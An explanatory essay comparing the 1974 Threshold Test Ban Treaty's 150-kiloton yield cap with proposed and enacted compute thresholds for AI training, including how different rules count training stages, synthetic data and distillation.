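# Nuclear yield limits as a precedent for capping the scale of AI training runs

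## What are the 150-kiloton test limit and the proposed caps on AI training?

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids both countries to test nuclear weapons underground with an explosive force above 150 kilotons but allows smaller underground tests. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), under which states would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. One detailed draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites the 1974 treaty as a precedent.

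Both limits apply to a proxy for something governments care about more but can measure less well. A test's yield is a guide to how destructive a country's next warheads will be, and the computation used to train a model is a rougher guide to what the model will be able to do.

### Yield, testing and the treaty's history

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 yielded about 13 to 15 kt. A weapon tested at the treaty's 150 kt limit would be at least ten times as powerful, so the treaty still allowed both sides to test bombs that could destroy a city.

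A government tests a nuclear weapon to learn whether the design works and how large its yield is. Without that evidence, its armed forces have less reason to trust the warhead, especially in a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) emphasizes this link between tested, reliable warheads and first-strike capability. Both countries had run many tests above 150 kt in the 1960s. Under the limit, neither could test a design in the megaton range (a megaton is 1,000 kt), but each could keep the large warheads it already had.

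The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had first tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their talks, which opened in Geneva in 1958, failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification procedures the other two insisted on. In 1963 the three signed the narrower Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

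The 1974 treaty capped the yield of those underground tests at 150 kilotons. American experts went to Moscow for technical talks in the spring, and the two governments agreed on the treaty at a summit there in July. A protocol confined weapon tests to designated sites and required each side to give the other data on the sites' geology, because the seismic signal from an explosion of a given yield varies with the surrounding rock. Article I also committed the parties to keep negotiating toward an end to all testing.

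More than sixteen years passed before the treaty became binding. The US government did not send it to the Senate until July 1976 because it first had to finish a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions (those for civil purposes such as excavation). In 1976, each country separately announced that it would observe the 150 kt limit pending ratification, and for fourteen years the limit depended on these two declarations of intent. Talks on stronger verification began in November 1987 and led to new protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

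### Training compute

A modern AI model is a network of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the output. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that most treaty proposals measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers instead quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

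The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24, though the two look similar on the page.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at a common level of numerical precision. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Under assumptions they call realistic but optimistic, Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same pace, 10^26 would take two centuries, so developers who train at that scale link thousands of chips together.

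The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took far less, around 3 × 10^24. Most such figures are estimates, because companies seldom publish their own. When Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

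On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the company has clarified that the figure includes post-training, the further training a model receives after its first large run. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

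That is lower than outsiders had estimated. Epoch AI had put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it marked the estimate as speculative. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027. The overall trend is evidently a weaker guide to any one leading developer's compute than it seemed.

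### Caps and trigger thresholds

Numbers like these already appear in law, but as trigger thresholds rather than caps like the one in the 1974 treaty. A cap forbids an activity above a given level. A trigger threshold leaves the activity legal above that level but adds duties, such as reporting or testing. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls caps "strict" thresholds and trigger thresholds "regulated" ones.

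The European Union's AI Act sets a trigger threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed parts of the Act, but the delay described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* applies to "high-risk AI systems",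 a separate category whose rules now apply from December 2027.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original bill covered models above 10^26 whose computation also cost more than $100 million. The final text adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) gives the figure as 10^26 in both states. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

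The two states' laws mostly require disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that they require identical transparency reports and identical "frontier AI frameworks", in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Neither these laws nor the European one forbids a training run because of its size. A company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it meets the resulting duties.

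This difference affects the consequences of choosing the wrong number. Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a lower trigger threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to bring more of the company's own models under regulation, IT之家 reports. If 10^25 turns out to be too low, some developers of harmless models will have done unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap at the same figure would have prevented them from training those models at all. A cap set too high would allow the runs it was meant to stop.

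An agreement can set a cap and also allow monitoring of permitted activity above a lower threshold, as the nuclear treaty has done since 1990. Alongside the 150 kt cap, its new protocols allow the other side to conduct an on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kt. Above 50 kt, the other side may also use hydrodynamic measurement, which estimates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion.

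### The proposed caps

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early draft treaty of this kind for AI in 2023. Their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it called the "Moratorium Threshold". GPT-4, then the best-known large model, had already used about twenty times that much. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

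Scholefield and colleagues found that drafts for international agreements generally start their controls at lower levels than national laws do, anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some drafts would allow only a joint international laboratory to build models above a certain threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft reserves development above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and forbids all development above 2.5 × 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their absolute prohibitions begin between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

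Caps can also be based on measures other than computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise, without a treaty, not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but also listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

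The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement, which would limit training, track AI chips and restrict certain research. The authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

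Three numbers define the training limits. The "Strict Threshold" is 10^24 FLOP, and no training run may exceed it. The authors chose this figure because they expect models below it to be safe with present methods, and it leaves some margin for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has already exceeded the threshold, using about three times as much compute in training.

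The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and is mainly meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, but the authors think it is feasible to stop people from modifying them on a large scale. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

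The lowest number, 10^22, is the "Monitored Threshold". Anyone planning a run above it must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing before it starts. This is closer to a licence and much stricter than the European or Californian thresholds, which let developers train without permission. A companion version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, keeps the same three numbers but allows the run to go ahead if the international authority neither responds within 30 days nor asks for more time. Neither version requires any oversight below 10^22.

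| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model at this level |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: runs above this need approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: cap on post-training |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: cap on all training runs |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: extra duties above this |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 10^26 | California and New York: disclosure duties above this |
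| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |

The paper describes these figures as best guesses that would need further study, and it allows for changes during and after negotiation. As proposed, the cap would be one five-hundredth the size of the largest known training run.

### The appeal to the 1974 treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as an example of a quantitative cap in the precedent note for their draft's article on training limits. They argue that such caps are common in international agreements because a number prevents disputes over what a verbal standard means. They also say that the treaty hindered, at least somewhat, the development of larger "city buster" warheads. They see a parallel in AI, where, as of mid-2025, creating more capable and therefore more hazardous models required larger training runs.

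They admit that the parallel is partial. Their cap is also meant to reduce the risk that a developer accidentally reaches an unforeseen level of capability and cannot go back. Nuclear testers did not face that danger in the same form, since a bomb somewhat larger than expected is still the same kind of weapon.

The draft cites other treaties to justify a limit below what developers already do. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. The 1974 treaty seems a closer match, because it also set a limit below what both sides had already tested but took away no existing weapons. The AI draft similarly forbids new large training runs but lets people keep using the models they have.

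The authors write that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and they base their case for effectiveness largely on arguments about AI itself. On that reading, the treaty is evidence that two hostile powers could agree on a number and declare that they would keep to it, but not that a cap on FLOP would hold back dangerous AI. Comparisons with nuclear arms control have a wider use, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Hatz answers the common objection that the two technologies differ too much by arguing that it is also worth knowing about a nuclear policy that succeeded in its own field but would fail for AI.

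## Why cap an activity instead of banning it?

The Soviet Union's first proposal in 1974 was a complete ban on underground tests, which the United States rejected. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, explaining why to President Nixon on 20 June. Under the Soviet offer, either country could withdraw if other nuclear powers kept testing, as China and France clearly would. Kissinger thought the offer was a manoeuvre against China and doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban. The Soviets then suggested a yield threshold.

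Disagreement over verification had blocked a full test ban since 1958. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, which reviewed the options for Kissinger in March 1974, explains that Washington still insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while Moscow would accept only monitoring from outside. Distant seismic stations could by then identify about 98 percent of seismic events as strong as an ordinary explosion above 5 kt. But a country could, in theory, muffle a test of up to 50 kt by firing it in soft soil or a cavity.

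Lodal also considered two other partial limits. A quota on the number of tests would be unverifiable, since a country can fire several devices at once, as the United States had done. A moratorium might remove the urgency to negotiate a treaty. The two sides had tried one from 1958 to 1961, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that many hurried tests came before it. A cap also faced weaker opposition at home. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American warhead programme, disliked any new limit as a step toward a full ban, but a cap would at least let testing continue.

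Lodal still advised Kissinger to take no initiative, but the coming summit changed the calculation. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to sign a strategic arms agreement there and, when they saw it would not be ready, wanted a quick test treaty as evidence of success. Brezhnev had said in a televised speech on 14 June that he was willing to limit or halt underground tests, according to the State Department's *Telegram 9209 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. At the summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Nixon that a treaty would strengthen his position in public opinion. Brezhnev also wanted the text to name a complete ban as the goal. Kissinger accepted the goal but refused a deadline, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

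Nixon had told his advisers in June that he never thought a test ban was "any damn good". He believed Congress would hold back American weapons programmes in any case, so a treaty with equal limits would mainly restrain the Soviets. Back home, he presented the treaty as a significant extension of the 1963 ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

### From 75 to 150 kilotons

The American figure for the yield limit doubled during the spring and summer. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended 75 kt. Nixon's formal decision, which Kissinger (1974) sent to the agencies as *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set a minimum of 100 kt. Van der Vink and Paine write that Nixon offered 100 kt in Moscow, but that Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviets could answer, after learning overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger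 insisted on at least 150 kt.

The minutes of 20 June, a week before the summit, only partly fit this account. Kissinger said the United States had already set the figure "for now at 150 kilotons". Schlesinger said the difference between 75 and 150 kilotons was not very great for the United States, and that a lower number might even be to its advantage.

There is better evidence that the weapons agencies as a whole pushed the number up. NonProArchive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023) summarises a joint paper from that June in which the Defense Department and the AEC asked for a threshold at seismic magnitude 5.8 and for freedom to modernise American forces. White House staff equated magnitude 5.75 with about 140 kt in hard rock, so the agencies were asking for roughly what they got. General Ernest Graves, who took part in the effort, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of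 Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves* that it had tripled the threshold originally proposed, which would put the original proposal at 50 kt.

The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev heard a different account in 1984 from William Hyland, a former Kissinger aide, and quotes his diary of the conversation in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). Hyland said the American military wanted 600 kt, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150. Timerbaev was not in the room for the final bargaining and does not vouch for these details, but his account of the Soviet side is first-hand. The Soviet weapons agencies wanted permission for one or two tests above a megaton and three or four at 500 kt. The diplomats put the question off, partly because they could not have defended a one-megaton limit to other countries. When Brezhnev accepted 150 kt at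 the summit, he called it "a big concession".

Stations outside the testing country could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kt, so the choice among them did not depend on verification. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose 150 because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in test sites by barring both sides from very large weapon tests. Large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, and testing at the alternative, Amchitka Island in Alaska, caused political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, where American officials believed it had tested up to about three megatons underground.

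### Too high to matter, or a frozen Soviet lead?

The sharpest early criticism of the level came from inside the White House. In a second memorandum that March, Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt (a senior Kissinger adviser) warned that a limit near 140 kt would be "an international laughing matter" without a firm commitment to lower it. They called a threshold treaty "essentially a cosmetic agreement" and predicted that supporters of a full ban would not back it. Iklé told the June meeting that the higher the limit, the more people would see it as no limit at all.

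The treaty set no schedule for lowering the cap, and the prediction about its supporters seems to have been right. Kissinger later wrote, in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that the treaty failed at home because of indifference. The cap may also have required little sacrifice, since, according to Timerbaev, both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s.

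Other critics thought the cap did harm. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) reports arms control sceptics' view that the cap would freeze a great Soviet advantage in high-yield warheads and leave the United States with weapons poorly suited to destroying hardened targets such as missile silos. Schlesinger had raised a version of this objection in June 1974. The United States led in small, efficient warheads and the Soviet Union had concentrated on large ones, so he argued that a cap would let the Soviets catch up at low yields while stopping the Americans from catching up at high ones. Kissinger answered that the cap would also stop the Soviets from testing new large warheads for their bigger missiles, so they could not turn the missiles' size into an advantage in yield.

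Timerbaev's figures partly support both men. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States exploded seven devices above 150 kt and the Soviet Union carried out 18 such tests. The cap therefore ended a kind of testing that the Soviets did more often, but only after they had collected the results. Schlesinger himself told the meeting that a complete halt to testing would not severely damage the United States, because missile accuracy now mattered more than better warheads. If he was right, the cap preserved a Soviet lead that was losing value, and the complaint that the cap did too little is the stronger of the two.

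### A cap as the working part of a ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the yield of underground nuclear tests instead of banning them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans the development of superintelligence and uses a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs as one of the main means of enforcing that ban.

A ban on superintelligence needs a numerical limit because the result it forbids may be recognisable only after training is over, whereas instruments can register a nuclear test when it happens. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the group would ideally limit capabilities directly. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Developers can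 estimate training compute before a run begins. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive.

A ban on all training would avoid the need to choose a limit, but it would also forbid much harmless work. The institute's stated aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk.

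The institute admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how a larger model's errors in predicting text will shrink as compute grows. It does not predict when a model will become able to do something specific, such as carry out AI research on its own. The formula also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving fast. The institute therefore describes the 10^24 limit as a gamble that no one could build superintelligence at that scale with the methods available when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake hard.

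This is a good argument for a low cap, but not for 10^24 specifically. The institute also considers today's frontier models not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though the largest known training run is 500 times the cap. Algorithmic progress explains part of this margin. The institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent trend is faster. At a threefold rate, progress would offset a factor of 500 in less than six years. It would offset a factor of three to nine in the one or two years the institute expects to pass before an agreement takes effect. The margin is small for a halt that might last decades, which helps to explain why the draft restricts research as well as training.

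In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler treat compute only as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They leave decisions about safeguards to later evaluation of the model itself. This approach works if an evaluation can find the danger while the developer still controls the model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on this, so they want to stop the run before it starts.

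Instead of limiting training, others would build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools first. They also concede that newer methods improve a model's answers by using more computation when it is run, and that if these keep advancing, a limit on training will hold back AI less.

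### Caps above and below current practice

The nuclear cap was below the largest tests of its day but high enough for both weapons programmes to continue. The closest equivalent in AI would be a limit of around 10^26 FLOP, which would have prohibited Grok 4's training run but allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Scher cap is a hundred times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, and would rule out all new frontier models. The institute estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars.

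Most of the reasons for choosing a cap in 1974 favour the higher kind of limit. At 150 kt, both powers could keep working on their arsenals while China and France went on testing outside the treaty. A low AI cap would not work if other developers stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. Monitoring also favours a high cap. The institute notes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run, but it decided not to give this much weight. Leaders who want a quick diplomatic success also have reason to prefer a high cap, since they can sign one without asking their own industries to give up much.

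The argument about test sites applies better to AI, except that the United States now holds the advantage. A limit on training compute would take away much of the value of owning the most chips, just as the yield limit took away the value of the Soviet test site at Novaya Zemlya. The United States gained from the yield limit in 1974, but it would have more to lose from a compute limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

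A cap above current practice could still restrict AI training more than it restricted nuclear testing. Interest in very large nuclear tests was already fading in 1974, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest training runs would reach a cap of 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the largest known run, in about two years. Governments might find it easier to agree on a limit that nobody has reached yet, but developers might make dangerous progress while staying below it.

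Concessions are also riskier in negotiations over a compute cap than in those over a yield cap. No new danger begins at 151 kt, so the American side could move from 100 to 150 kt without defeating the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues think that there is a dangerous level of training compute, somewhere above what developers have reached so far. Raising the cap tenfold to win a reluctant government's signature might be harmless, or it might allow a training run that the agreement was meant to prevent, and the negotiators would have no way to tell which.

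## What counts as one explosion or one training run?

If a developer splits one long training run into two halves, each uses half the compute, but the finished model is the same. A cap on training runs therefore depends on a rule for where one run ends and the next begins. The 150 kt limit needed a similar rule for explosions. The negotiators of the nuclear treaties defined theirs in kilometres and seconds, while the existing AI rules mostly list the activities a developer must count.

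### Several explosions at once

Firing several nuclear devices at once makes a yield limit harder to check. Distant stations estimate yield from the strength of the seismic waves. If two nearby devices go off within a fraction of a second, their waves overlap and a station may register a single event. Two permitted 100 kt tests could then look like one forbidden 200 kt test. A country could also fire a single 200 kt device and claim it was two smaller ones.

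The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which Nixon and Brezhnev signed, limits the yield of a "test" without defining the word. Its 1990 protocol defines a test as either a single explosion at a test site, or two or more that occur there within a circle 2 km across and within a tenth of a second. The yield of the test is the sum of the yields of all its explosions. The protocol also treats everything inside one canister as one explosion, however many devices the canister holds.

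If two 100 kt devices go off 1 km and 0.05 seconds apart at a test site, they count as one 200 kt test, which the treaty forbids. If they go off a full second apart, they count as two 100 kt tests, both within the limit. The protocol also requires the two governments to agree in advance on how to verify two tests above 35 kt that are to take place less than two seconds apart. When the other side plans to measure a multiple test with buried cables, the canisters must normally be at least 50 metres apart. The testing country must also time the explosions so that a cable can record each shock wave over at least 30 metres.

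The companion treaty on civil explosions, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), has a looser definition because a project such as a canal might need a long row of charges. Explosions form a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of no more than 40 km each can connect all the firing points. No single explosion may exceed 150 kt. A group may exceed 150 kt in total only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield, and no group may exceed 1,500 kt, the equivalent of ten explosions of the maximum size.

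Under the original protocol, foreign observers could measure each explosion's yield with their own equipment whenever a group's planned total yield was above 150 kt. Above 500 kt, they could also set up a local network of seismic stations. The stricter 1990 version, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*, allows no group above 150 kt until the two governments agree on specific procedures for measuring every explosion in it.

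The nuclear rules seem to add yields together mainly because instruments might fail to measure them separately. Ten explosions of 150 kt do not show a designer whether a 1,500 kt warhead works, so a large total did little harm as long as the other side could measure each part. In AI training the total matters, because each stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced and the finished model benefits from every stage. An AI cap would therefore need a rule for adding stages together even if every measurement were perfect.

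### Which stages count together

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) adds these stages together, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at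 least 3 × 10^25 operations.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also treats post-training as a separate run. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The caps of 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training apply to each run, and the article that sets them has no rule for adding successive runs together. Read literally, the article would let a developer put a model through twenty rounds of reinforcement learning at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, because each round would stay under the post-training cap.

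Inspectors would have to approve each of those rounds and could refuse, but the limit would then depend on their judgement instead of a number. The gap looks easy to close with a sentence requiring that all runs on one model be added together.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, give the broadest count. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company counts as part of the same model.

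One of the Commission's two methods of calculation shows why it makes no difference how many sites or months the work takes. For each group of identical chips, the developer calculates

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The same sum works for chips in different cities.

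According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modification by a different company counts only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The Commission's guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which serves as a guide to whether a model is "general-purpose". For that threshold, developers include only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

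### Synthetic data, distillation and abandoned runs

Much of the compute behind a model may go into work that doesn't update its parameters. For example, many developers train on synthetic data, which another model has generated. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including any samples the developer throws away. It exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

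Neither of the other two rules mentions this compute. Generating text does not change a model's parameters, so it appears to fall outside the definition of a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and SB 53 lists only training and later modifications. The survey *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds places any obligation on inference, the running of a finished model. Synthetic data blurs the line between training and inference, since one model has to run to produce the data that trains another.

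In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A developer can therefore give a small model some of the abilities of a very large one and report only a fraction of the compute behind them. When first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended law uses California's definition, which has no such clause, so the provision seems to have disappeared.

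Distillation matters more under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, because a developer could distill an existing model trained with more compute than the cap allows, such as DeepSeek-V3, into a new one below the cap. The draft's list of approved techniques is a partial safeguard, since runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list and the authorities could leave distillation off it.

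A developer can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. The European Commission then adds up the compute that went into all of them. The definition by Scher and colleagues covers "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and simple averaging is arguably neither search nor learning. If so, a developer could merge two models trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each into one that took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, without any single run exceeding the cap.

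The draft is in one respect stricter than the Commission about abandoned runs. It counts any process that optimizes parameters as a training run, whether or not the developer keeps the result, so a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement even if the company deleted the model the next day. The Commission leaves out evaluations and experiments that improve a model only through what the staff learn from them, because neither directly makes the model more capable. The draft also counts large searches for good training settings as training runs, but does not specify whether all the trial models in a search count together as one run.

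Even the Commission's long list leaves some cases open. It excludes the compute for training a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but does not specifically mention the compute for running one. *Thomson* (2026) includes this compute. It reports that 32 chips did nothing but score answers throughout each reinforcement-learning stage, and counts them as a separate block. Another company could leave such chips out and believe it was following the same guidelines. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, also points to the need for standard methods of estimating training compute.

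### Converting number formats

Chips can store a model's numbers with more or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but a chip can usually process them faster, roughly doubling its speed each time the number of bits halves. A cap in FLOP therefore needs a rule on whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. California's law doesn't adjust for precision either, but it includes integer operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two totals, the actual number of operations and the equivalent number in the 16-bit format FP16.

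The definition does not include a conversion formula, but the draft's measure of chip capacity is proportional to the number of bits. On that basis, 10^24 operations with 32-bit numbers would count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The same number of 8-bit operations would be equivalent to only 5 × 10^23 in FP16, but would still count as 10^24 because the count never falls below the actual number of operations. The same chips would reach the cap in about half the time with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who estimates the total from the number of chips and hours has to know which format the developer used.

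### One model under three rules

To compare only the counting rules, we can apply each one to the same hypothetical cap of 10^24 FLOP. The actual American and European thresholds are much higher.

A company pre-trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common approximation for large language models, given by the European Commission, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company next uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic data with another of its models and keeps the data private. It fine-tunes the new model on this data with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and finishes with a round of reinforcement learning that takes another 9 × 10^22 FLOP. All the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers.

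| Stage | FLOP | Scher and colleagues | State of California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^23 | One run, cap 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10^23 | Not a training run | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 × 10^23 | One run, cap 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^23 | One run, cap 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
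| Total | | No total, each run below its cap | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.28 × 10^24 |
| Result with a cap of 10^24 | | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

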